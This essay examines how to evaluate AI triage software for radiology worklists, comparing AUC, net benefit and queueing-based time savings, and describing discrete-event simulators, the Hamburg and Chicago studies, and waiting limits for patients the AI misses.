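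(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

A perfect model still has a loss of one quarter, all of it caused by badly chosen thresholds.

The reply shows that AUC can be a consistent average, but that is less helpful to somebody deciding whether to install a particular device. A hospital normally runs a triage device at one threshold, which isn't the best one for every possible balance of costs and isn't set to a random patient's score.

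Halligan and colleagues also ran into a practical problem when they tested software that helps radiologists find polyps in CT scans of the colon. The radiologists rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. Without the software, they gave false-positive ratings to a median of only 2 of the 107 patients, so the data covered only the lower left of the ROC plot and the rest of the curve was extrapolated. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, which analyses the same kind of data, reports that only 15% to 47% of the patients contributed to each reader's curve. Changing the curve-fitting method moved the AUC by more than the usual difference between tests in published studies, and the AUC led to very different conclusions than sensitivity and specificity did.

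An AI model scores every image, so its developer can draw the whole ROC curve without extrapolating. Outsiders often can't, because they see only one sensitivity and one specificity. The Chicago researchers had only one published point, so they assumed normal distributions to fit a curve through it. The table above rests on a similar assumption, which affects the savings at every threshold except the published operating point.

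### What AUC is good for

These limits don't make AUC a bad measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues, writing for the STRATOS initiative, assessed 32 performance measures for predictive models in medicine against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that on average a wrong model can't score better than one that gives the true probabilities. It should also either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures, including AUC, met both criteria. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is popular in machine learning, was the only one that met neither.

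They also defended AUC against the common complaint that it looks too good when a disease is rare. Critics often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead, a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. That measure changes with prevalence and ignores true negatives, the healthy patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Ignoring them is a flaw when evaluating triage, because leaving healthy patients unflagged keeps the front of the queue short.

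The same group says that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful on its own. It recommends that every study report AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models (2025)*, makes the same four recommendations. *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* describes another effort, which set out a machine-readable vocabulary of performance measures in 2026 so that buyers and regulators can check whether two developers mean the same thing by a term.

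AUC does not depend on the decision threshold or disease prevalence, so researchers can use it to track one model across hospitals that differ in both. If the AUC drops at a new hospital, the model is ranking patients less well there, and changing the threshold will not fully fix that. Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing different models by AUCs from different hospitals, because the patients differ too, and obvious cases are easier to rank than subtle ones.

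AUC also gives some indication of a model's potential. If one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, for any threshold on the lower curve there is one on the higher curve that saves more time. The curves of the two models in the table don't cross. At their best thresholds, the stronger model saves 36.1 minutes and the weaker one saves 29.5. The stronger model saves less time than the weaker one only when somebody sets its threshold badly. Halligan and colleagues take a similar view from a clinical perspective, arguing that AUC is most useful early on, before anyone knows the setting in which the test will be used.

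A simulator needs the ROC curve as an input, but not the area under it. The user of the FDA's *Multi-QuCAD* enters a sensitivity and a specificity for each device, and the agency suggests that clinicians use the tool to explore different thresholds. They can do that only if they know which pairs of sensitivity and specificity the device can achieve. For a hospital planning to use such a tool, a table of ten operating points from the manufacturer would be more useful than an AUC to three decimal places.

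### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed a way of including the harm of errors in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a method that took account of clinical consequences but needed no data beyond what a validation study already has. Their starting point is the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20%, one man in five like him has cancer and four don't. Since he is indifferent at that point, he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A risk threshold is therefore also a statement about harms, and the formula uses it to set the weight of a false positive:

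net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and pₜ is the risk threshold. Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient after a deduction for false positives, and its highest possible value is the prevalence. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of treating everybody and that of treating nobody, which is zero. Plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable risk thresholds gives the decision curve.

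For ADNEX at a risk threshold of 10%, the weight on false positives is 1/9. The model put 578 of the 894 women at high risk, 414 of them correctly, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 would give 0.428. The gain is about 1.4 net true positives per 100 women, which is small for a model with an AUC of 0.91. Nearly half of these women had cancer, so advanced surgery for all of them was already a fairly good policy by this measure. AUC doesn't show this because it doesn't compare the model with what doctors could do without it.

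Halligan and colleagues use a version of net benefit that compares two tests directly. They multiply the change in specificity by the odds of being healthy, divide the result by W, and add the change in sensitivity. W is the number of false positives that one extra true positive is worth. In a second study of the polyp software, with 16 radiologists and 112 cases, they set W to 3 after consulting clinicians and found a net benefit of 6.2%. Later research suggested that patients would accept a far higher W, so this analysis had undervalued the software. Choosing W is the hard part of the method, but readers who disagree with the choice can at least see it.

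In the queue example, the device flags 95 sick patients and 99 healthy ones per 1,000. At a risk threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.095 − 0.099/9, or 0.084, out of a possible 0.1. The formula doesn't include traffic or the number of radiologists, so net benefit is 0.084 whether the clinic is quiet or overloaded. The table shows net benefit beside the minutes saved in a quiet and a busy clinic, for the same five settings as before.

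| AUC | False-positive rate | Net benefit | Minutes saved, traffic 0.3 | Minutes saved, traffic 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.979 | 1% | 0.070 | 2.8 | 26.8 |
| 0.979 | 11% | 0.084 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 0.979 | 50% | 0.050 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| 0.979 | 90% | 0.010 | 0.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.883 | 20% | 0.060 | 2.5 | 27.3 |

Net benefit ranks the five settings in the same order as time saved in the quiet clinic, but not in the busy one. In the busy clinic, the stronger model with a false-positive rate of 50% is second from the bottom on net benefit but second from the top on time saved. When the risk threshold equals the prevalence, as it does here, net benefit is the prevalence multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). The time saved is proportional to the same quantity divided by (1 − p·r), where p is the share of scans flagged and r is the traffic. When traffic is light, this divisor is close to 1, so the two rankings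 agree. When traffic is heavy, the divisor is smaller for settings that flag more scans, which increases their time saved relative to the others.

Net benefit accounts for unequal harms but not for time. An analyst could try to include time through the weight on false alarms. At traffic 0.8, catching one more sick patient per 1,000 adds 0.46 minutes to the average time saved for the sick, and one more false alarm subtracts 0.013 minutes, so one extra catch is worth about 34 false alarms. At traffic 0.3, it is worth about 12. These ratios correspond to risk thresholds of about 3% and 8%. They count only the waits of patients with the disease, and omit everyone else on the list and any irritation the false alarms cause. Even with these omissions, the weight that suits a triage device changes with the traffic, perhaps several times a day, and the analyst needs a queueing model to find it.

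Net benefit also counts every true positive in full, even when the hospital has nobody free to treat the patient, though researchers have adapted it for limited staff. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from a single yes-or-no decision to a continuum of decisions, which could suit hospitals that sort the worklist by score instead of using a flag.

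### What manufacturers must show for clearance

The FDA's rule for triage devices (21 CFR 892.2080) requires manufacturers to provide evidence of effective triage, describe the algorithm, fix their test protocol in advance and test the software on its own, without a radiologist. The test images must include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance in each. This requirement guards against the kind of score shift described above, at least for the scanners in the test. The rule doesn't prescribe an AUC, a net benefit or a queueing calculation.

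The public summaries of 510(k) applications rely heavily on sensitivity and specificity. The Chicago paper counted eight cleared devices for blood clots in the lungs, all with reported sensitivity and specificity above 80%. For the device installed in Chicago, made by Aidoc, the summary gives a sensitivity of 90.6% (confidence interval 82.2% to 95.9%) and a specificity of 89.9% (82.2% to 95.1%).

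These figures are more useful to a hospital than an AUC because they describe the device's performance at the threshold it uses. They can go straight into the wait formula. For the busy radiologist in the example, a device with Aidoc's values would save 33.9 minutes per sick patient. The saving would be 28.8 minutes if both true values were at the bottom of their intervals and 36.9 if both were at the top. The uncertainty left by the manufacturer's test therefore spans about eight minutes, far less than the difference between a quiet and a busy clinic.

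Manufacturers can't know the traffic in every hospital, but they could report the time saved at several traffic levels. The FDA offers Multi-QuCAD to developers for roughly this purpose, to estimate time savings and delays in different clinical settings. These estimates would still be predictions, and a buyer would need to see how they compare with measured times.

Evidence about patient outcomes is much scarcer. The census found that only three of 1,357 AI devices had been tested on them. Accuracy measured after installation doesn't fill this gap. In *Patterns*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration in use and still harm patients. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patients do badly, and the model looks accurate. A triage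 device mostly avoids this problem, because flagging a scan can't change whether it showed a collapsed lung.

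## How a workflow simulator is built and checked

The waiting-time formulas assume that scans arrive at the same average rate day and night. Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example, who can read six scans an hour, receives 7.2 an hour during a 12-hour day and 2.4 an hour at night. The average is still 4.8 an hour and the traffic intensity 0.8, so the FIFO formula still gives an average wait of 40 minutes. But by the end of the day about 14 scans have piled up, and the last daytime patient waits well over two hours. The backlog takes four hours of the night to clear. Even if scans arrived and readings ended at perfectly regular intervals within each period, the average wait would be 60 minutes. Applying the formula to the day alone doesn't help, because the traffic intensity is then 1.2 and the formula only works below 1.

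In the Chicago hospital's records, a new exam arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. The average interval also varied between working days, mostly from 1.6 to 2.7 minutes. Staffing changes with the shifts, a chest X-ray takes less time to read than a CT scan, and several radiologists share a list. Queueing theory can handle some of these complications one at a time, usually by approximation, but a simulator can handle them all at once because it imitates the department scan by scan and measures the waits.

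### The algorithm

A discrete-event simulation keeps a clock and a list of upcoming events. In a reading room only two kinds of event matter: a scan arrives, or a radiologist finishes one. Nothing changes in between, so the program jumps straight from one event to the next. With one triage device, the core of the program looks roughly like this:

```
create the patients, once:
    arrival = previous arrival + random gap
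    sick    = yes, with probability = prevalence
    flagged = yes, with probability = sensitivity if sick,
                                      1 - specificity if not
    reading = random reading time

for each world (without AI, with AI):
    start with an empty worklist and all readers free
    repeat until every scan has a report:
        move the clock to the next event
        if a scan arrives:
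            with AI and flagged: insert it after the last flagged scan
            otherwise:           add it at the end of the list
        if a reader finishes: that reader is free
        while a reader is free and the list is not empty:
            the reader takes the top scan
            wait = clock - arrival
            the reading ends at clock + reading
```

The simulator represents the AI device as two probabilities, without using images or a neural network. To decide whether the AI flags a sick patient at 95% sensitivity, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flags the scan if the number is below 0.95. Misses are therefore random, whereas a real model tends to miss subtle cases. Those cases may also be slower to read or less urgent, and this simple version ignores any such link.

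Thompson and colleagues add a step at the start, in which each patient has some chance of being an emergency that goes ahead of everyone else. They also assume preemptive reading, where a higher-priority scan interrupts the one being read, so their program has to return the interrupted scan to the queue with its remaining reading time. The program above lets the reader finish the current scan first.

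Making a simulator more realistic mostly means changing its inputs. If arrivals vary by hour, the program can generate scans at the busiest hour's rate and randomly discard some in quieter hours, a method called thinning. A shift change is another event, at which readers leave or join. Reading times can come from a hospital's records instead of an exponential distribution. The Hamburg researchers built their simulator around such local records. The FDA's programs keep the steady arrivals and exponential reading times of the formulas. Their main advantage over the formulas is that they can handle any number of radiologists and unequal reading times.

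### The same patients with and without the AI

The program creates the patients once and sends the same ones through both worlds, with the same arrival times and the same reading times. Here are five scans for one radiologist, with all times in minutes:

| Scan | Arrives | Reading time | Patient | Flagged | Wait without AI | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | healthy | no | 0 | 0 |
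| B | 3 | 8 | healthy | no | 9 | 28 |
| C | 5 | 10 | healthy | yes | 15 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 6 | sick | no | 23 | 32 |
| E | 9 | 9 | sick | yes | 27 | 13 |

The radiologist finishes scan A at minute 12, with four others waiting. With the AI, C and E are read next. Patient E waits 14 minutes less and patient D, whom the AI missed, waits 9 minutes more, so the sick patients save 2.5 minutes on average. No hospital can observe these individual differences, because each real patient's scan is read either with the AI or without it.

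Pairing also reduces noise, but by different amounts for patients with and without the disease. In the earlier example with a traffic intensity of 0.8, patients without the disease wait an average of 40 minutes without the device and 44 with it. A single simulated run of 2,000 patients typically gets each average wrong by about 10 minutes, which would hide the 4-minute delay if the two worlds had different patients. With the same patients, a rush happens in both worlds and its effect largely cancels out, leaving an error of only a minute or two in the difference. Pairing reduces noise much less when estimating the time saved for patients with the disease. With the device, nearly all of them wait a couple of minutes even during a rush, so almost all the noise comes from the FIFO world and little of it cancels.

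The program should draw arrivals, reading times, disease and the AI's calls from separate streams of random numbers, so that the pairing holds when the user changes a setting. With one shared stream, a single extra draw would change every patient after it.

### Repeated runs and the warm-up period

A run of 2,000 patients covers more than 17 days of work, but its error is still 10 minutes because one slow reading delays everybody behind it. Long waits therefore come in clusters, and 2,000 waits carry far less information than 2,000 independent measurements. The error grows with traffic, and at a traffic level of 0.9 it is typically about 40 minutes, on a true average of 90.

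Thompson and colleagues therefore ran the simulation 200 times, with about 2,000 patients in each run. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, averaging 200 runs reduces the typical error in the FIFO wait from 10 minutes to 0.7, for a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 minutes. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs. Mastrianni and colleagues, who needed reliable averages for several diseases at once, used 1,000 runs of 10,000 patients.

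A run usually begins with an empty list, so its first patients wait less than usual. Heather, Monks and colleagues (2026) recommend discarding this warm-up period in their modelling guide, *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation*. The modeller plots the results against simulated time and cuts off the part before the curve levels out. In the 17-day example, starting empty lowers the average wait by only about 0.4 minutes, but the error has the same sign in every run, so adding runs doesn't remove it. A model of a reading room that closes at night needs no warm-up, but it does need a realistic backlog for the morning.

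A simulator's confidence interval covers only the variation from random draws. With enough runs, the interval becomes very narrow even if the reading time the user entered is wrong.

### Inputs from hospital timestamps

Hospitals collect timestamps for billing and record-keeping, so turning them into simulator inputs takes a lot of guesswork. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* describes this process for Chicago in unusual detail.

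Staff there typed in the time each scan ended, while the computer logged the time of the report. In 5,327 of 16,579 lung CT exams, nearly a third, the report appeared to come before the scan ended. The researchers dropped these exams and argued that this hardly affects the comparison, because they cleaned the data the same way before and after the AI was introduced. But the dropped exams were probably ones with quick reports. If the device produced more quick reports, the cleaning would remove more exams from the later period and make the device look less useful than it was.

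Reading times were harder to get. Mansuri, Li and colleagues, who studied AI triage at a large academic hospital, noted in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents* (2025) that there is little data on how long radiologists take to interpret a scan. In Chicago, the researchers estimated reading times from the gaps between case closures. They used only residents' gaps, because senior radiologists do other work between cases, and discarded gaps longer than an hour and days on which a resident read fewer than 30 cases. The estimated average reading time was 12.1 minutes for lung CTs with a clot, 11.4 for other lung CTs and 6.1 for everything else.

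A gap between timestamps also includes any time the resident spent waiting for work, on the phone or at lunch. If the gaps included all the idle time, the average gap for each of three radiologists would be exactly three times the average interval between arrivals, and the calculated traffic intensity would be 1 however quiet the department was. Discarding the longest gaps reduces this bias, but nobody can tell from the timestamps how much remains.

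In a busy department, small errors in the reading time greatly change the predicted wait. The Chicago inputs imply that three radiologists sharing the daytime list would be busy about 95% of the time. The standard formula for three readers gives an average FIFO wait of about 35 minutes. That wait would be 16 minutes if readings took 5% less time and about seven hours if they took 5% more. The number of radiologists matters just as much, but the timestamps didn't include it. The department's radiologists said that three or four were usually available, so the researchers ran the model with two to five. With four, the formula gives a wait of just over two minutes, so a triage device could save almost no time.

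The exponential assumption fitted arrivals and exams other than lung CTs almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), but R² averaged only 0.72 for lung CTs with a clot. Only 15 residents had read at least ten of those scans.

The device's accuracy came from the manufacturer's FDA summary, and it may differ from the accuracy at a particular hospital. In *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), a threshold that caught 95% of the emergencies in one set of brain scans caught 90% in other scans from the same hospital and month, and 89% at a second hospital. A simulator user can test the effect of such a drop by entering a lower sensitivity. For the Chicago department, a true sensitivity of 75% instead of the reported 90.6% would reduce the time saved by about a sixth, which is much less than the effect of misjudging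 the reading time by 5%.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the program does what its designer intended. Validation means checking that the design resembles the real department closely enough.

Researchers usually verify a triage simulator by running a case that queueing theory can solve and comparing the results. Thompson and colleagues did this with one and two radiologists, and the time savings predicted by theory fell well within the simulation's 95% confidence intervals. The FDA lists four such comparisons for multi-QuCAD, the last with nine diseases and four devices. In the three-disease comparison, Mastrianni and colleagues found that theory and simulation mostly agreed to within 10%. The scatter was widest in very quiet clinics, where few simulated patients had the disease. When they made reading times unequal, the disagreement reached 25% for one group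 of patients, or about five minutes on a 20-minute delay.

Kleinrock's conservation law gives another check, which works even on a handful of patients. Multiplying each wait in the table of five scans by that scan's reading time and adding the results gives 603 in both worlds. For one radiologist who never stops mid-scan, the totals must match, so a difference would mean a bug. Heather and colleagues also recommend cruder tests, such as giving the model very many patients or almost none. They wrote the same models in both Python and R and compared the results.

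A simulator can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about real hospitals, because the program and the formula share assumptions, such as that radiologists always open flagged scans first. Only a comparison with real hospital times can test these assumptions, and the Chicago study made such a comparison for a single device. Mastrianni and colleagues say that no clinical confirmation exists yet for several devices together. It would require knowing every condition on a mixed reading list, as well as when each scan joined the list, when a radiologist opened it and when the report was finished.

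### Reporting standards

Outsiders can judge a simulation only if its designers report what they did. *Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* (Monks, Currie and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 114 simulation studies of mobile networks. None of the studies described the random number generator, and 93% didn't mention the distortion caused by starting the simulation with an empty system. To improve reporting, the paper introduces the STRESS guidelines, a set of 20-item checklists for different kinds of simulation. The items cover the study's objectives, the model's logic, data, experiments, software and access to the code.

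Following the reporting checklist for discrete-event simulation, which the STARS project on reusable simulation models reproduces on its website, would settle most of the ambiguities in triage studies. Each study would have to report the rule that orders each queue, how arrivals vary, any data cleaning, the warm-up period, and the number of runs and the reason for it. For example, it would have to state whether an urgent case can interrupt a reading in progress.

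A checklist doesn't guarantee that anybody can rerun the model. Heather and colleagues cite a review of 564 healthcare simulation studies, of which only 8.3% shared their model. Even a shared model may not reproduce the published results. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) describes an attempt to regenerate the results of eight published models with open code. It fully succeeded for four, after up to 28 hours of troubleshooting per model. A common obstacle was that the numbers in the article didn't match those in the code. The FDA publishes the code of both QuCAD and multi-QuCAD, so a hospital or a competitor can at least inspect them. According to *On simulation reuse in healthcare applications*, the FDA and other certifying bodies are moving towards clear standards for validating and documenting simulations, so formal requirements may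 follow.

### Simulations with real radiologists

All the programs above assume that the AI doesn't change how fast radiologists read. To test that, researchers can simulate the worklist but let real radiologists read the scans. Lee and colleagues did this with 1,795 consecutive brain CTs from the emergency department of a hospital in Gangneung, South Korea. Their model was trained only on scans of healthy people. It reconstructs the closest normal version of each new scan and scores the difference, so it can flag many kinds of emergency rather than just one disease. At the chosen threshold, it caught 78% of the 197 emergencies and left 81% of the other scans unflagged.

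Two radiologists, each with at least 14 years' experience, took part in a randomised crossover test. The researchers divided the scans at random into two groups, then into blocks of 23, each representing the list a doctor faces at one time. In the first session, each radiologist read one group with the AI and the other without it. At least two weeks later they swapped the groups, so each radiologist read every scan both ways, the human equivalent of paired worlds. The AI moved suspected emergencies to the top of the block and marked them in red. Radiologists could also display the suspected lesion on the image, which the FDA does not allow a triage device to do.

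The clock for each wait started when the radiologist opened the block. These are the median times in seconds:

| Scans | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies (197) | Wait | 422.5 | 70.5 |
| Emergencies (197) | Turnaround | 445.0 | 88.5 |
| Emergencies the AI missed (44) | Wait | 358.0 | 449.8 |
| Other scans (1,598) | Wait | 327.0 | 364.8 |

With the AI, the median emergency was opened almost six minutes sooner. The emergencies it missed typically waited 71 seconds longer than they would have without it. These were fewer than a quarter of all emergencies but accounted for about two thirds of the total time that emergencies still spent waiting.

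The benefit is probably somewhat overstated. Emergencies and other scans should wait equally long on average in a randomly ordered block. Without the AI, though, emergencies waited an average of 437 seconds and other scans 335, so the emergencies apparently came later in their blocks than expected from random ordering. The mean saving would be about 200 seconds instead of 289 if it were measured against the average wait of all scans without the AI.

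Lee and colleagues did not expect the delay to other patients to be so much smaller than the time saved for emergencies. They suggested that emergencies were few and that radiologists read the other scans faster with the AI. The small number of emergencies explains nearly all of the difference. There were about eight other scans for each emergency, so if the total waiting time had stayed the same, a mean saving of 289 seconds per emergency would have delayed each of the others by about 36 seconds. The actual mean delay was 31 seconds.

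The faster reading contradicts the simulators' assumption. Reading times for emergencies didn't change significantly. For the other scans, the average fell from 31.2 to 29.7 seconds, or about 5%, although false alarms took about 3 seconds longer. In a department as busy as the Chicago model implies, a 5% drop in reading time would more than halve the average wait without any reordering. The test involved two radiologists in an artificial setting, so it can't show that such a change would last, and Lee and colleagues call for further study. If radiologists speed up because they trust an unflagged scan to be normal, they might also overlook more, though in this test they spent as long as before on the emergencies the AI had missed.

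The test differs from a working department in other ways. All 23 scans are there from the start, there are no interruptions, and the radiologists knew nothing about the patients' clinical condition. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that queue size, case difficulty and interruptions could all change the results. Reading all the scans twice takes each radiologist about 30 hours, so researchers can't repeat the test 200 times or try ten staffing levels. They could do both in a computer simulation that uses the measured reading times as inputs.

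## The longest waits: what happens to patients the model misses

In the example with one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, sick patients whom the device misses wait an average of nine minutes longer than under FIFO. Even if that average is tolerable, a few of them could wait most of the night. Baltruschat and colleagues built their Hamburg simulation partly to find out how long the longest delays become and whether a simple rule would shorten them.

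### The Hamburg simulation

The simulator has four inputs. The first two are the gaps between one X-ray and the next and the gaps between one finished report and the next, at each time of day, taken from the timestamps of 1,408 chest X-rays. The gaps between reports include phone calls and breaks, and the researchers dropped any gap longer than two and a half hours. For the third input, a radiologist labelled the findings in 600 X-rays from the hospital. Only 31% were normal, since most of the patients were inpatients, and 3.8% showed a pneumothorax. The fourth input is the accuracy of the neural networks that do the triage. The networks were trained mostly on data from outpatients, so the researchers expected them to be less accurate in the researchers' own hospital than in the simulation.

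Two experienced radiologists ranked eight findings from most to least urgent: pneumothorax, congestion, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltrate, atelectasis (a part of the lung without air), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), mass and foreign object. A new X-ray goes behind every X-ray whose flag is at least as urgent, and one without a flag goes to the end of the list. The paper's abstract puts congestion fourth instead of second, but the simulated times fit the order above.

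The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. A single virtual radiologist worked through the list and cleared it every 24 hours.

Before the main runs, the researchers looked for the best threshold for pneumothorax by trying false-positive rates between 0% and 100%. The average turnaround was shortest at 5%. Testing every combination of thresholds for eight findings would have taken too much computing, so they used 5% for all eight. At that setting the networks catch 82% of pneumothoraces and 86% of pleural effusions, but only 51% of masses. The researchers therefore added a second setting that catches 95% of every finding, to see whether it would shorten the longest turnaround. Its false-positive rate reaches 78% for foreign objects.

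These are the results for patients with a pneumothorax, in minutes:

| Reading order | Average turnaround | Longest turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI, 5% false positives | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI, 5% missed | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI, 5% false positives, with a waiting limit | 38.5 | 979 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

(The abstract quotes the average of 35.6 and the maximum of 1,293 as if they belonged together, but they come from different runs.)

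The AI's mistakes added only about five minutes to the average turnaround, but they raised the longest from just over 5 hours with a perfect classifier to nearly 20. The longest turnaround under FIFO was almost 15 hours.

The pneumothoraces that the AI missed were still reported fairly quickly on average. The flagged ones can't have averaged less than the 30.3 minutes achieved with a perfect classifier, when no false alarms compete for the front of the list. Since the average for all pneumothoraces was 35.6 minutes, the 18% that the AI missed must have averaged about an hour at most, less than the 80 minutes under FIFO. Many of these patients probably had a second finding, such as fluid around the lung, that the networks did flag.

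The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for these differences, but this adds little because their test compares averages over a million simulated X-rays. With that many, almost any difference is statistically significant. The abstract also gives this p-value for the differences between the longest turnarounds, which the test doesn't examine.

A better check is to compare the simulated FIFO list with the hospital's own records. The averages agree at 80 minutes, but the longest turnaround was 1,041 minutes among the 1,408 real X-rays and only 940 among a million simulated ones. A sample 700 times as large should contain longer ones, so the simulator probably leaves out some of the hospital's worst nights. Dropping the long gaps between reports and clearing the list every day could both have this effect. If so, the longest simulated turnarounds with AI are probably too short as well.

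### Why a more sensitive setting did not help

Raising the AI's sensitivity for pneumothorax from 82% to 95% made the longest turnaround slightly longer. About 38,000 of the simulated patients had a pneumothorax, so the AI missed roughly 6,900 of them at 82% and still missed about 1,900 at 95%. Just one of those 1,900 arriving during a very long backlog is enough to set the maximum.

Missed patients also had more scans ahead of them at the sensitive setting. The networks mark about 8% of all X-rays as pneumothorax at the 5% false-positive setting and 23% at the sensitive one. False alarms for the other seven findings add to this. If the networks' errors for different findings are independent, the share of normal X-rays with no flag falls from about two thirds at the first setting to about 1% at the sensitive one. A missed patient with no flag then waits behind almost the entire list, including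 many healthy people falsely flagged for a foreign object.

The same thing happens in the one-reader example. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 99.8%, which brings the false-positive rate to 50%, cuts the number of missed patients by a factor of about 24. Yet among 38,000 sick patients, the expected longest wait falls only from about 450 minutes to about 430.

### Delays from the ranking itself

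Missed findings are not the only cause of very long turnarounds. A classifier that never makes a mistake still has to put somebody last. These are the longest turnarounds for each group in the Hamburg simulation, in minutes:

| Finding | FIFO | Perfect classifier | AI, 5% false positives | AI with a waiting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 890 | 320 | 1,178 | 979 |
| Congestion | 916 | 510 | 2,018 | 1,357 |
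| Pleural effusion | 932 | 1,016 | 2,144 | 1,357 |
| Infiltrate | 916 | 1,110 | 2,144 | 1,279 |
| Atelectasis | 906 | 1,361 | 1,958 | 1,357 |
| Cardiomegaly | 932 | 1,332 | 1,698 | 1,357 |
| Mass | 902 | 1,301 | 1,556 | 1,320 |
| Foreign object | 930 | 2,053 | 2,093 | 1,357 |
| Normal | 940 | 2,087 | 2,093 | 1,412 |

The perfect classifier shortened the longest turnaround only for the two most urgent findings. For atelectasis, the longest turnaround rose from 906 minutes under FIFO to 1,361 with the perfect classifier and 1,958 with the real one. So 455 of the extra 1,052 minutes come from ranking other findings higher, and the other 597 come from the networks' mistakes. For patients with normal X-rays, almost all of the increase comes from the ranking. A better model could not remove the delay caused by the ranking.

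Some of these turnarounds exceed 24 hours, although the virtual radiologist clears the list once a day. This can happen if the clearing time varies. For example, an X-ray could wait nearly two days if the list is cleared just after midnight on Monday and next cleared late on Tuesday evening. The paper doesn't explain the daily clearing rule further, although the rule limits how long an X-ray can wait.

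### The waiting limit

To protect patients the AI misses, the researchers gave every X-ray a maximum waiting time. An X-ray that passes this limit gets the highest urgency and moves to the front of the list, whatever the networks found.

The limit shortened the longest turnaround by 15% to 40%, depending on the finding, and added only 2.9 minutes to the average for pneumothorax. In the researchers' table, the longest turnaround for pneumothorax with the limit is 979 minutes, 89 minutes longer than under FIFO, although they concluded that the limit had brought it back to the current standard. For every other group, the longest turnaround is still 40% to 50% longer than under FIFO.

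The claim fits an earlier version of the study better. *Intelligent Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization by CNNs* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020), a preprint based on one week of records, set the limit at 600 minutes. With that limit, the longest turnaround for pneumothorax was 694 minutes, compared with 697 under FIFO. The published version adds a second week of data and reports different results, but it repeats the conclusion almost word for word.

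An X-ray can exceed the limit by hours because reaching the front of the list doesn't guarantee an immediate reading. In the preprint, at least one pleural effusion had a turnaround of 920 minutes, more than five hours past the limit. After a bad night, many X-rays reach the limit at about the same time. They all get the highest urgency and have to wait behind each other and any X-rays flagged for pneumothorax.

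A lower limit makes this crowding worse. If the radiologist in the one-reader example adopted a limit of 30 minutes, nearly half of the unflagged patients would wait long enough to move up and join the flagged patients, and the flag would lose much of its value. With a limit of zero, every scan has the highest urgency and the list is back to FIFO. With a limit of four hours, fewer than 2% of unflagged patients would reach it, and the flagged patients' waits would barely change. Baltruschat and colleagues make the same point about their own list, where no limit could bring the longest turnaround for pneumothorax down to the 320 minutes of a perfect classifier.

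A department therefore has to choose the limit to suit its own traffic. The preprint based the limit on the longest turnaround in the FIFO simulation, but that maximum is a poor guide because it depends heavily on the sample.

### Maximum or percentile

The longest wait grows with the number of patients simulated. In the one-reader example, the chance that a patient waits longer than t minutes under FIFO is

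P(wait > t) = r·e^(−(1−r)·t/T)

With r = 0.8 and T = 10 minutes, this chance halves for every 35 extra minutes. It never reaches zero, so running the simulation longer will eventually produce a longer wait. Each tenfold increase in the number of simulated patients adds about 115 minutes to the expected longest wait.

The Hamburg results show a slight version of this effect. Under FIFO the finding has no influence on the reading order, and the averages for all groups lie between 80.1 and 81.0 minutes. But the two rarest findings, pneumothorax and mass, have the lowest maxima (890 and 902 minutes), and normal X-rays, which are much more common, have the highest (940 minutes). The maximum varies even more in the hospital's own records. The longest turnaround was 316 minutes in the single week used for the preprint and 1,041 minutes in the two weeks used for the published paper, while the average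 only rose from 71 to 80 minutes.

A percentile is steadier than the maximum. The 99th percentile is the wait that 99% of patients stay under, and in the one-reader example it is 219 minutes under FIFO, whether the simulation covers ten thousand patients or ten million. In the Hamburg simulation, the 99th percentile for pneumothorax would be based on about 380 patients instead of one. Emergency departments already set percentile targets. *Analysing the ED Patient Flow Management Problem by Using Accumulating Priority Queues* (Cildoz, Mallor and Ibarra, 2018) lists the targets for a five-level triage scale. For example, a doctor should see 95% of patients in the second most urgent category within 15 minutes.

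Percentiles can mislead too, if they cover all sick patients together. Here are the waits in the one-reader example, with the usual device at 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity:

| Sick patients | Average wait | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Share waiting over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, under FIFO | 40 min | 139 min | 219 min | 7.3% |
| All, with the device | 4 min | 22 min | about 85 min | 0.6% |
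| Only those missed | 49 min | 171 min | 270 min | 11% |

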